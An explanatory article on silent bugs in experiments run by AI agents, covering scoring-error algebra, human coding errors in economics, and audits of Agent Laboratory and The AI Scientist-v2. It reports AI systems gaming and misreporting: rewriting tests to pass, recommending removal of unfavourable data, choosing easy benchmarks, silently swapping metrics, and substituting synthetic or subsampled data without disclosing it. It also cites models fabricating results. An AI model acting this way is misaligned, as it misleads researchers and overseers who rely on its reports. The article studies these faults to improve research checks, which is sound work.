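# Silent bugs in experiments run by AI agents, and the cross-checks that find them

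## How an AI-run experiment works, and when a bug looks like a result

An AI-run experiment is a study in which an AI agent writes or runs the code that carries out the trials, scores them or analyses the scores. An agent is a language model that can call tools, read what they return and choose its next step. A harness is the code around the model that sends it prompts, offers it tools, collects its outputs and passes them to the scorer. The scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each output a score. Most of these studies compare conditions, also called arms, which are versions of a treatment, such as two wordings of a prompt.

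Unlike a bug that stops the program and gets fixed, a silent bug in this code raises no error and leaves outputs that look normal, so the run finishes and the agent writes up the scores. If the bug changes one condition's scores more than the other's, the results table shows a difference that the treatment did not cause. A reader who sees only the table cannot tell this spurious effect from a real one.

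### How much research agents do in 2026

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of a study and chooses its own next action within that stage. AI tools used for ordinary papers now meet this definition. For *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a preprint on how agents respond to tool errors, AI tools wrote the stimulus generators, run scripts and analysis scripts, operated the measurement runs and drafted the manuscript, all under the first author's direction. Other systems work with less direction. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one called FARS that ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers.

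The broadest figures come from the laboratories, and no outsider has confirmed them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%) or writing code for inference and serving systems (25%). OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026). Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

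Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic found no area of this work in which Claude ran fully on its own. The estimate relies partly on AI judgment. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and a separate Claude model judged how automated each was, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by the Chinese outlet IT之家.

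### One study, step by step

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a model solves more arithmetic word problems when prompted to check its work. The prompt contains only the problem in the plain condition, and also includes the instruction to check in the checking condition. The model may use a calculator in both conditions.

The agent starts with a prompt template for each condition and a script that inserts the problems. A misspelt variable name can drop the checking instruction, so that both conditions receive the same text and any real effect disappears. A bigger danger is that the agent adds worked examples to the checking prompt and takes them from the file that holds the test problems. Some prompts will then contain the answer to the question in them. This is an information leak, which means that information reaches a model, scorer or condition that the design meant to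 keep it from.

The harness then runs the trials. Each time the model calls the calculator, the harness must return the result. The path that carries the outcome of one step back to the agent and shapes its next step is called a feedback loop. If the harness keeps only the last few thousand characters of a conversation, calculator results will drop out mostly in the checking condition, because checking makes conversations longer, and the model will continue without them. The research agent has its own feedback loop, in which it looks at pilot scores and revises its code. If a cache keeps returning yesterday's scores, the agent will revise the experiment in response to scores that its changes can't affect.

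A parser, usually a few lines of code, then finds the final answer in each output. Suppose the agent wrote the parser after looking at some plain outputs, which all ended with "Answer:" and a number. Some outputs from the checking condition end with a sentence instead ("so the total is indeed 42"). The parser finds no match in these and returns an empty value. The scorer compares the empty value with the answer key and records a failure, though all the code ran as written. The scorer can also have bugs of its own, such as an answer key shifted by one row or a text comparison that treats "1,000" and "1000" as different numbers. If the scorer is a judge model, it may see the condition's name in a file path, which is another information leak.

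Bugs can also enter through the analysis script the agent uses to compare the scores, and two preprints describe recorded cases. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that read and ran the code of time-series projects, apparently done by people. It found data loaded in reverse chronological order, observations that the code silently dropped, and a benchmark figure computed on simulated data instead of the real data. All of this code ran without error. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) studies decision-making in a game and a conveyor simulator. The first version of its statistic for how often two players agreed included decisions made without ammunition. Agents had written the study's analysis scripts, so an agent probably introduced the error. The project's own checks caught it before publication.

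The agent writes the report last, drafting it from a summary table that is several files removed from the raw outputs. Kong and colleagues warn that errors made early in a study can grow downstream, because AI systems produce plausible text without keeping track of the evidence behind it. In the arithmetic study, if the checking condition scores lower, the agent can easily explain that models told to check their work change correct answers to wrong ones, and many readers would find that believable.

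Most of these faults are information leaks, broken feedback loops or wrong scoring, if wrong scoring includes any error between the raw output and the number in the table. The boundaries are blurry, and the missing instruction fits none of the three, but the categories help a researcher decide whether to rescore the outputs or rerun the trials. Wrong scoring leaves the outputs intact, so a researcher who has saved them can fix the parser and score them again. Rescoring also works for a leak that reaches only the scorer, once the researcher has closed the leak. A leak that reaches the model under test, or a broken feedback loop, changes the model's outputs. Even perfect scoring would still show the false difference, so the researcher has to run the trials again.

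*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that most categories of bug in such code also occur in code that people write. The main exception is hallucination, where a model uses a function or library that does not exist. Calling a nonexistent function can make the program fail, which is far better for an experiment than a parser that silently returns nothing.

### Why an uneven error creates a difference

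A little algebra shows when a scoring fault hides an effect and when it makes one. Let t be the true success rate in a condition, m the share of good outputs that the scorer marks as failures, and f the share of bad outputs that it marks as successes. Then

observed rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

The first term counts the good outputs that the scorer passes, and the second counts the bad ones it passes by mistake. The formula comes from medical testing, where 1 − m is a test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) both apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. The second paper also points out that the direction of the error depends on t. With m at 0.1 and f at 0.3, a scorer overestimates any model whose true rate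 is below 75% and underestimates any model whose true rate is higher.

Take first a scorer that errs equally in both conditions. Subtract one observed rate from the other, and the part of the error that does not depend on t cancels:

observed difference = true difference × (1 − m − f)

If the true rates are 70% and 50%, with m = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the observed rates are 59% and 45%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. If the true rates are equal, the observed rates differ only by chance. Equal error rates in both conditions can therefore hide a real effect, but on average they do not create a false one.

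That holds for differences between rates, as long as m and f add up to less than one. Beyond that point the scorer is worse than a coin toss, and the difference changes sign. Other measures, such as ratios, react differently. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* uses a hypothetical clinical trial in which 80% of patients respond to a treatment and 40% to the control, a difference of 40 points and a ratio of 2. If the scorer misses a fifth of the responders in both arms, the formula gives rates of 64% and 32%, so the difference falls to 32 points while the ratio stays at 2. If the scorer instead counts a fifth of the non-responders as responders, the rates become 84% and 52%, and the ratio drops to about 1.6. "An equal error shrinks the effect" is therefore a good rule of thumb, but whether it holds depends on which measure the study reports.

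A condition-correlated error occurs more often in one condition than another. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. Suppose the checking instruction in the arithmetic study has no effect, and both conditions truly succeed 60% of the time. No bad output passes, so f is zero. The parser reads every plain output correctly but misses 20% of the good outputs in the checking condition. The plain condition then scores 60%, while the checking condition scores 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The instruction appears to lower the success rate by 12 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

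With equal true rates and f at zero, the false gap is t times the difference in m. The same parser would create a gap of 18 points on easy problems that models solve 90% of the time, but only 2 points on hard ones that they solve 10% of the time. A scorer that passes bad outputs in one condition distorts results most on hard problems. An uneven error can also reverse a real effect. If the instruction to check raised the true success rate from 60% to 70%, the faulty parser would lower the measured rate to 56%, and the instruction would look slightly harmful.

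The usual next step is a significance test, which makes matters worse in this situation. The test divides the observed difference by its standard error, the typical size of chance fluctuations, to get z. The p-value is the probability of a z at least that large if the two conditions had the same underlying rate. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, but the 12-point difference doesn't, so adding trials makes z larger and p smaller.

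| Trials per condition | Scores | z | p | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% and 48% | 1.2 | 0.23 | −7 to 31 points |
| 500 | 60% and 48% | 3.8 | 0.0001 | 6 to 18 points |
| 5,000 | 60% and 48% | 12 | about 2 × 10⁻³³ | 10 to 14 points |

The true gap is zero. With 50 trials, a cautious reader would rightly suspend judgement. With 5,000, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. The test correctly detects that the two sets of scores differ, but it accounts only for sampling noise, and the parser's error is systematic. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that systematic errors "would be present even in an infinitely large study". Agents make this problem worse because they can run extra trials so easily. In a case from the 2026 preprint *Adversarial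 Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, outputs cut off in one condition produced a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶ for an effect that almost entirely vanished after correction.

Running the study again does not reveal the bug either if the second run uses the same parser. A chance result tends to disappear when a study is repeated, but a result caused by the parser comes back every time. To find the bug, a researcher needs controls (trials whose correct result is known in advance) or triangulation (testing the claim a second way that does not share the code).

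When a bug affects only one condition, the treatment itself has often triggered it. A treatment that has any effect on a model will change the length, format or wording of its outputs, and parsers, token limits and judge models are sensitive to those properties. Randomly assigning problems to conditions doesn't prevent this, because the difference arises after the assignment.

Fiedler found an example with real data and no coding error. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with a known answer key, and had a third model, Mistral Large, judge the answers. Gemma scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen by the answer key but 12.7 points lower by the judge's raw verdicts (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3), because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A second judge model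 produced nearly the same reversal, so comparing the two judges would not have exposed the error. A standard correction for judge errors widened Gemma's false deficit to 33 points when it used one set of error rates for both models, and produced intervals too wide to be useful when it used separate rates for each. Only PPI++, which starts from the accuracy in a labelled sample of each model's answers and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts, correctly put Gemma ahead, though it overstated the lead.

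### Bugs, gaming, fabrication and choices of method

Several other problems can put a misleading number into a paper, and they call for different remedies. Fabrication is the clearest contrast. No run produced a fabricated number, whereas a silent bug produces its number in a real run with real logs, and anyone who reruns the code will get the same false answer. Kong and colleagues report that even the most capable language models still fabricate results under pressure. An outsider may be unable to tell fabrication from a bug. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had published code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

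Gaming is pursuing a score in a way that defeats its purpose, as when an agent told to make a test suite pass rewrites the tests. It shifts results towards what somebody wants, whereas a bug like the faulty parser above would have lowered the checking condition's score whatever the researcher had hoped for. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a preprint about an agent that helps staff analyse product experiments, describes a problem similar to gaming. Experimenters wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended ways to get them, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. The code worked and each number was correct, but the way they were selected was at fault. An agent can run twenty analyses in minutes, and if the data contain no effect, twenty independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one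 "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

A bug can be hard to distinguish from gaming, because the difference depends on what the agent was trying to do. The same edit to a scorer could be accidental or deliberate. The code alone rarely shows which it was, but the transcript (the full record of a run, including its prompts, messages, tool calls and tool outputs) sometimes does.

Bugs are hardest to distinguish from reasonable differences in method. Suppose the researcher had written down beforehand that an answer counts only if it appears on a line beginning "Answer:". Then 48% correctly measures how often models answer correctly and in the required form, and a researcher who prefers to score the arithmetic alone is disagreeing about method. Without that rule, a paper that uses the same parser to claim "checking reduces accuracy" is wrong. The parser is then a bug because the code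 doesn't compute what the paper claims. A rough test is to show the line of code to whoever is responsible for the study and ask whether they would defend it. The game study had counted decisions taken without ammunition, and it corrected the statistic and reported the error.

Code can also match its description exactly and still answer the wrong question. For *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude proposed an experiment on whether AI reviewers can find bugs without a written specification, and a Claude Code agent implemented it. The first version used five short functions with planted textbook errors, and the reviewing model found every error in every run. But the correct behaviour of a binary search or a leap-year rule is common knowledge, so the reviewer already had a specification, and the paper concedes that the experiment had not tested its question. A line-by-line audit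 of the code would have found nothing to correct. With bugs that only a specialist would recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%.

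## Before AI agents: coding errors in research run by people

People wrote silent bugs into published research long before AI agents did. The best-known example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff on public debt and economic growth. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, cite it as a widely read finding that omitted data because of a spreadsheet error. The spreadsheet still produced averages, but the growth figure for heavily indebted countries was too low. The error stood for about three years, until Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reworked the figures in 2013. They also objected to the paper's choice of years and its weighting of countries, which had changed the result more than the spreadsheet error had.

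### How many published papers contain errors

One famous case can't show how common such errors are. The best estimate for the social sciences comes from the Institute for Replication, which recruits researchers to rework recent papers with the original data and code. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, report on its first 110 articles, all from leading journals that require authors to share both. The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles, not counting trivial faults such as missing software packages or broken file paths. The rate was 26% in economics and 16% in political science. (With 79 economics articles and 31 in political science, those two rates average out at about 23%.)

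Not all of these errors affected an article's conclusions, but some were serious:

- Some datasets contained duplicated observations on a large scale, which makes a sample look bigger than it is. If every row appears twice, the estimate stays the same but the standard error shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. A z of 1.5 (p = 0.13) then becomes 2.1 (p = 0.03).
- Some code mislabelled the main treatment variable for many or all observations. Swapping every label reverses the sign of the effect. Swapping a random fifth of the labels in each of two equal groups shrinks the effect to 60% of its true size.
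- One kind of error involved an incomplete difference-in-differences model. This model compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. If the code leaves out a term that the model needs, gaps that existed before the treatment can end up in the estimated effect.

More than 85% of the claims were still computationally reproducible, meaning that rerunning the original code on the original data gave the published numbers. Faulty code can pass this test because it produces the same faulty output each time. Most of the journals have staff who run the code before publication and compare its output with the article, but Brodeur and colleagues explain that these staff do not look for coding errors.

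Some teams did a more demanding check by rewriting the analysis, mostly in different statistical software and in a few cases without looking at the original code. Of 23 such exercises, 10 gave minor numerical differences and 3 gave major ones, which substantially changed at least one of the article's claims. Differences can also occur without a bug, because statistical packages round and generate random numbers differently.

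The true figure is probably higher than a quarter. The teams may have missed errors, and fewer than half of the articles came with both the raw data and the complete code that cleaned it, so teams often couldn't check that stage for mistakes. The journals were also unusually strict about sharing data and code, and the sample was not random. Teams usually chose their article from a short list, although fewer than 4% of them said they chose it because they doubted its main results.

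Errors also enter after the code has run. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress describes an automated check of statistical tables in economics journals. In 547 of 3,677 articles (14.8%), at least one reporting error in a main test changed whether the result counted as statistically significant. These are mistakes in the printed numbers, so the 14.8% can't be added to the quarter with coding errors.

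Human checkers also make mistakes. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes how Russell Poldrack checked a tenth of the papers behind a literature review by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked papers and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the results. Wessel's trainees then rechecked every paper, finding more mistakes and making new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error somewhere and never caught it.

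The closest equivalent for machine learning is a survey of leakage, which usually means that information about the test data gets into a model's training. For example, a team might fill in missing values with averages from the whole dataset before setting the test cases aside. The test cases then influence the training data, and the model's test score tends to be too high.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected 20 papers from 17 fields that documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The papers identified 329 affected studies. All 20 papers reported leakage, and six described more than one type. Kapoor and Narayanan call the count of affected studies a lower bound, partly because some errors are visible only in the code. The count can't be converted to an error rate, because they searched for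 papers that reported failures and there is no total number of studies to divide by.

Unlike most of the errors in the economics articles, leakage usually biases results in one direction, making a model look more accurate than it is, which is what the model's builders hoped to find. It can also create a false difference between two models that both have the leaked information, because a flexible model may make more use of it than a simple one.

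### An experiment on which errors people catch

If researchers look harder for bugs when a result surprises them, the bugs they miss will tend to support what they already believed. Ferman and Finamor tested this with a randomised experiment during the World Bank's recruitment of research assistants and fellows in 2024 and 2025. Their revised draft covers 1,036 candidates who started a data task and agreed to share their answers, down from 1,065 in the August 2025 draft.

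The candidates first read the results of six trials of programmes that matched teaching to pupils' level. All six effects were positive, between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations. The candidates then guessed the effect of a similar, invented programme, and more than 87% chose a value in that range. Next they received data from 480 schools in two states, with a data dictionary that defined a test score of 99 as missing.

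A candidate who overlooked this would treat the 99s as real marks, and the regression would run without an error message. The invented programme had no effect, and without the 99s the estimates were close to zero in both states. With the 99s included, the estimated effect was about −0.16 standard deviations in one state and about +0.15 in the other, both statistically significant. Pupils with real scores did equally well with and without the programme, so the false effect must have come from a condition-correlated error: missing scores, coded as 99, were more common in one group than in the other.

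Candidates were randomly assigned to two groups. One would get the negative, surprising estimate on the first regression and the positive one on the second, and the other would get them in the opposite order. Everyone could revise their answers at the end, and the recruiters used only the final version, so that the order would not put anyone at a disadvantage. Ferman and Finamor analysed the answers given before these revisions.

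Their main analysis uses the 788 candidates who had shown on an earlier question that they could run a regression and whose necessary data were complete. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Caught, expected result | Caught, unexpected result | Difference in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First regression | 7.8% | 8.8% | 1.03 (−2.87 to 4.93) | 0.61 |
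| Error first caught on the second regression | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.46 (−0.05 to 2.97) | 0.06 |
| Both combined | | | 1.41 (−0.02 to 2.84) | 0.051 |

By the second regression, candidates who had missed the error had seen two estimates with opposite signs, and that conflict alone might have led them to recheck the data. Both groups saw this conflict, but only one had just seen a surprising negative estimate. The difference between the groups therefore isolates the effect of the surprise, provided that the conflict is equally noticeable in either order.

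The headline claim, that people are "almost 20%" more likely to catch an error when the result is unexpected, comes from dividing the 1.41-percentage-point increase by the base rate of 7.8%. This gives 18%, with an interval from roughly zero to 36%. Even when the first regression produced a surprising result, more than nine in ten candidates missed the error, although the data dictionary documented the 99s.

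The evidence for the asymmetry is modest. Ferman and Finamor registered the experiment in 2021 with a planned sample of 800, and their analysis plan included only the comparison on the first regression, which shows no clear difference. That comparison has a standard error of two points, so it would reliably detect only a gap of about 5.6 points or more, four times the combined estimate. They added the other two estimates after seeing that the second regression offered a more precise comparison. Their reasoning is sound, but estimates chosen at that stage deserve less weight than ones planned in advance. The p-value for the combined estimate also rose from 0.0498 in the August draft to 0.0514 in the revision, a trivial change that crosses the conventional threshold of 0.05. Their plan called for a one-sided test, which gives p-values of 0.03 for the combined estimate and 0.30 for the planned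 comparison. Including candidates who had not shown that they could run a regression lowers the combined estimate to 0.97 points (two-sided p = 0.12).

The asymmetry was not visibly smaller among more skilled candidates. Those who scored above the median on the opening questions caught the error more often than the rest, but their estimated asymmetry was larger (1.4 points versus 0.6), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

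It is also unclear how far the result applies to working researchers. Most of the candidates had a master's degree or were studying for one. They had just read six positive findings, and they faced one kind of error in an invented study. They wanted the job, but had no reason to care whether the teaching programme worked. Ferman and Finamor suspect that researchers also check results less carefully when the results favour their hypothesis or look publishable, but the experiment did not test this. A researcher who has spent years on a hypothesis might check a welcome result less carefully than these candidates did. They might also check it more carefully, because a public correction would damage their reputation.

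### What uneven checking does to the surviving errors

A small calculation shows why even honest researchers could end up with biased results. Suppose that 200 analyses each contain one error. In 100 of them the error pushes the result towards what the researcher expects, and in the other 100 it pushes the result away. Let a be the share of errors that researchers catch when the result is expected, and b the share they catch when it is unexpected. Then

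share of surviving errors that favour the expectation = (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)]

If, for illustration, researchers catch 50% of the errors that favour the expected result and 60% of those that go against it, then out of 100 errors of each kind, 50 and 40 survive, and about 56% of the surviving errors favour the expectation. The rates in the World Bank experiment give a much smaller imbalance.

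| | Caught when expected | Caught when unexpected | Survivors, out of 100 each | Share favouring the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate from the experiment | 7.8% | 9.2% | 92 and 91 | 50.4% |
| Illustrative | 50% | 60% | 50 and 40 | 56% |
| Illustrative | 80% | 96% | 20 and 4 | 83% |

In all three rows, people are roughly 20% more likely to catch the error when the result is unexpected, yet the tilt ranges from negligible to severe. The 20% figure is therefore of little use for judging bias without the base rate, which is how often people catch errors overall. When they catch hardly any, nearly all errors survive whether or not the result was expected, but when they catch most, the few that survive are heavily weighted toward expected results.

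The average bias also depends on the size of the errors. If each error shifts a result by d, and researchers fully correct the ones they catch, the average shift across all 200 analyses is d(b − a)/2 towards the expectation. For errors worth 10 percentage points, the average shift is 0.07 points at the experiment's rates, 0.5 points at 50% and 60%, and 0.8 points at 80% and 96%. So a field's results could become more biased on average even as its researchers checked their work more and left fewer errors in total. If they checked expected results as hard as unexpected ones, a and b would be equal and the average bias in this model would be zero.

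In the model, errors push in both directions equally often, but leakage mostly raises accuracy. If 150 of the 200 errors pushed towards the expected result, and checking caught 50% of those and 60% of the rest, about 79% of the surviving errors would favour the expected result. Uneven checking would account for only a few points of that, because 75% of the errors favoured it before any checking.

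Sometimes the expected result is no effect. Ferman and Finamor point to placebo tests, in which a researcher looks for an effect where none should exist, to check that the method doesn't produce a false one. If a bug hides a real problem and the test finds no effect, the researcher has every reason to accept the result as a pass and move on. Negative controls in an AI-run experiment carry the same risk, whether a person or an agent reads the result.

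## 2025: The first tests of automated research systems

The candidates in the World Bank experiment at least looked at their own estimates and could notice surprising ones. In the first systems that automated a whole study, a language model did most of this checking, and it mainly checked whether the code ran and whether the results looked good. Two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, came out in early 2025 with open code, so outsiders could run them many times and see what went wrong.

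### From an idea to a paper

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a person's research idea. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, calls the system a co-pilot for researchers. A "PhD" agent collects papers and agrees a plan with a "Postdoc" agent, and engineer agents prepare the data and write the experiment. If the program fails to run, the system tries up to three repairs. If it runs, a language model reads the plan, code and output and scores how well they match, from 0 to 1. The system keeps the highest-scoring programs, edits them, scores them again and then writes a report. With the model GPT-4o, a paper cost $2.33. Automated reviewers gave the papers 6.1 out of 10 on average, while human reviewers gave them 3.8.

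*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also comes up with the research idea. The work is divided into four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. In each stage, the system writes many versions of the program and runs them in parallel. It labels a version "buggy" if the program crashes or if a vision model detects a problem in the plots, such as a missing legend. A language model then picks the best of the other versions based on their scores, training curves and plots, and the next stage builds on that version.

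A silent bug can pass all of these checks. A crash gives the agent an error message to work from, but a parser that returns nothing gives it only a low score. A bug that raises the score makes the faulty version more likely to be selected. The AI Scientist-v2 repeats its selected experiments with new random seeds, but it runs the same code each time, so the repeats contain the same bugs.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, which would have been enough for acceptance if a person had written it. The reviewers considered the paper technically sound, but Yamada and colleagues later checked it and found inaccurate figure captions and a possible overlap between datasets.

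### A task that no model had seen

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a preprint from Carnegie Mellon University, invented a task and ran both systems on it. Each item is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels a sequence "accept" if it meets all of several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red", and "reject" otherwise. The research system has to develop a program that learns to predict the label from examples.

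Luo and colleagues invented a task for several reasons. Most public benchmarks appear in language models' training data, so a good result on one may come from memory. Public benchmarks also differ in popularity, so a system might choose one because it is famous rather than easy. Inventing the task also let the researchers set the difficulty and work out the best score an honest method could reach.

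Their first test examined how the systems chose benchmarks. They built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, where the harder ones had more complex rules, more kinds of symbols or longer sequences. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked each system to choose four. The systems saw only each dataset's name and its supposed best previous score, and these scores were higher for the easier datasets.

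Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random choice would pick those four about once in 4,845 runs. The list was in random order, so this habit did not favour easy datasets. The AI Scientist-v2 did favour easy datasets when it could see the previous scores, taking 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the scores were hidden. This looks like cherry-picking, although a high previous score is also harder to beat. The instructions also asked the systems to explain how the datasets suited their algorithm's strengths, which could encourage a favourable choice.

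The metric test offered two equally defensible versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. Luo and colleagues reversed some of the test labels so that one metric came out lower than the other. A system that chose its metric to make its results look better would report only the higher one.

Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on their order in the prompt. When the prompt named the shape metric first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether it was the higher or lower of the two. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The other three runs reported only the shape metric when it was the higher one, but three cases are too few to show a preference. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead,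 such as the F1 score or the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system, but their results show that a system can silently replace the quantity it was told to measure.

### Test scores that were too high

Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels, without telling the systems, to find out whether the systems used the test answers during training. In some runs they reversed labels only in the validation and test sets, and in others in the training set as well. Even a program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then agree with only 80% or 70% of the test labels, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the program had seen those labels.

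Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, scoring 71.0%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. Luck would often add a full point on a sample of 1,000 test cases, but rarely on all 10,000. In another run, Agent Laboratory had made up a synthetic dataset, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. That run scored 66.0%, so comparing the score with the ceiling could not reveal the substitution. Luo and colleagues found it by inspecting the run. Neither of the two papers that the system wrote disclosed what it had done.

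The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs. One was only 0.3 points over, but the other four scored 97.5% or 100% where the ceiling was 70% or 80%. In these runs the system had again used a subset of the data or generated its own, and it did not always report this in its papers. The data it generated may have had no reversed labels, which would explain the perfect scores.

So neither system had trained on the test data. In the recorded talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025), Kasirzadeh says the systems did peek at the test data, but gives no figures. The current version of the preprint reports every run and attributes the high scores to replaced or reduced data, so it is the better source.

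The agents wrote the code that replaced the supplied data. If a paper compares its method's score of 100% on data the agents made with a reference score of 70% on the supplied data, the 30-point gap is spurious because the scores come from different tests, even if all the code ran as written. Trying out a program on a small sample is normal, but it is a fault to report the sample's score as the result on the full dataset.

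### Choosing results by their test score

The most serious fault was in the part of each system's human-written harness that decides which experiment to keep. In both systems, the language model that compares the experiments has access to their test scores. Good practice is to choose between methods on a validation set and use the test set once, at the end.

Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from the systems' logs, each with five candidate experiments that ranked the same way on training, validation and test scores. In a second version of each set, they reversed only the test scores, so the best candidate by training and validation had the worst test score. A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version, ten per project.

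| Rank by training and validation score | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst candidate in 98 of 200 choices, though it had never chosen it before the reversal. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less strongly. The published p-values treat the 200 choices as independent, but they are not, because each project appears ten times. This hardly matters for The AI Scientist-v2, because its 98 choices of the worst candidate must come from at least ten different projects.

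Choosing by test score inflates the result even if every run is correct. A test score is partly skill and partly luck, because a method may happen to suit the particular cases in the test set. The highest of many scores will usually belong to a method that was lucky. Suppose that k methods all have the same true accuracy p, and that each takes a test of n cases with independent luck. Then

expected best score ≈ p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

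The square root is the typical size of the luck in a single score. The factor c grows with the number of methods: it is about 1.16 for the best of 5, 1.87 for the best of 20 and 2.51 for the best of 100. If the true accuracy is 70%, the best score will be too high by this many points on average:

| Test cases | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
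| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

If a system tests 20 methods on 1,000 cases, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and reports only the best result, that result will be about 72.7%. An equally good baseline that is run only once will score about 70%, so the new method will appear to be about 2.7 points better. An audit of the winning program would find nothing wrong with it, because the error comes from leaving the other 19 runs out of the paper.

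In practice the methods are tested on the same cases, so their chance errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller than in the table. Repeated editing in response to test scores can increase it again. The first row also shows why undisclosed subsampling makes selection worse, since chance affects scores more on a smaller test. Repeating the winning experiment with new seeds, as The AI Scientist-v2 does, removes some of the luck in training, but the winner is still scored on the test cases used to select it. Using new test cases would bring the expected score back to 70%.

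The reversal experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much they inflated the results in any real paper. Excellent validation scores rarely accompany terrible test scores outside a setup like this one. Luo and colleagues also studied whether an AI auditor finds these faults more easily with the logs and code than with the paper alone.

### An experiment that never assigned anyone to a condition

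AI Village is a project in which several AI models, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work towards a common goal. In 2025 the models had two weeks to run an experiment with human participants on how much people trust recommendations from an AI. The group included GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The two accounts of the experiment both come from the project itself. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* is a timeline that Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised, and it carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* is a signed account that matches the timeline on the main points.

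The agents planned a design with three factors, two with three levels and one with two, for a total of 18 conditions. (Tekofsky writes of 90 conditions, but according to the timeline 90 was the number of stimulus variations.) The agents calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition, and recruited 39. Claude Opus 4.1 built the survey, which asked participants for the last digit of their birth year. The agents meant to use the digit to assign people to conditions, but none of them built the assignment step. A single digit has only ten values, so it could not have assigned people to all 18 conditions on its own.

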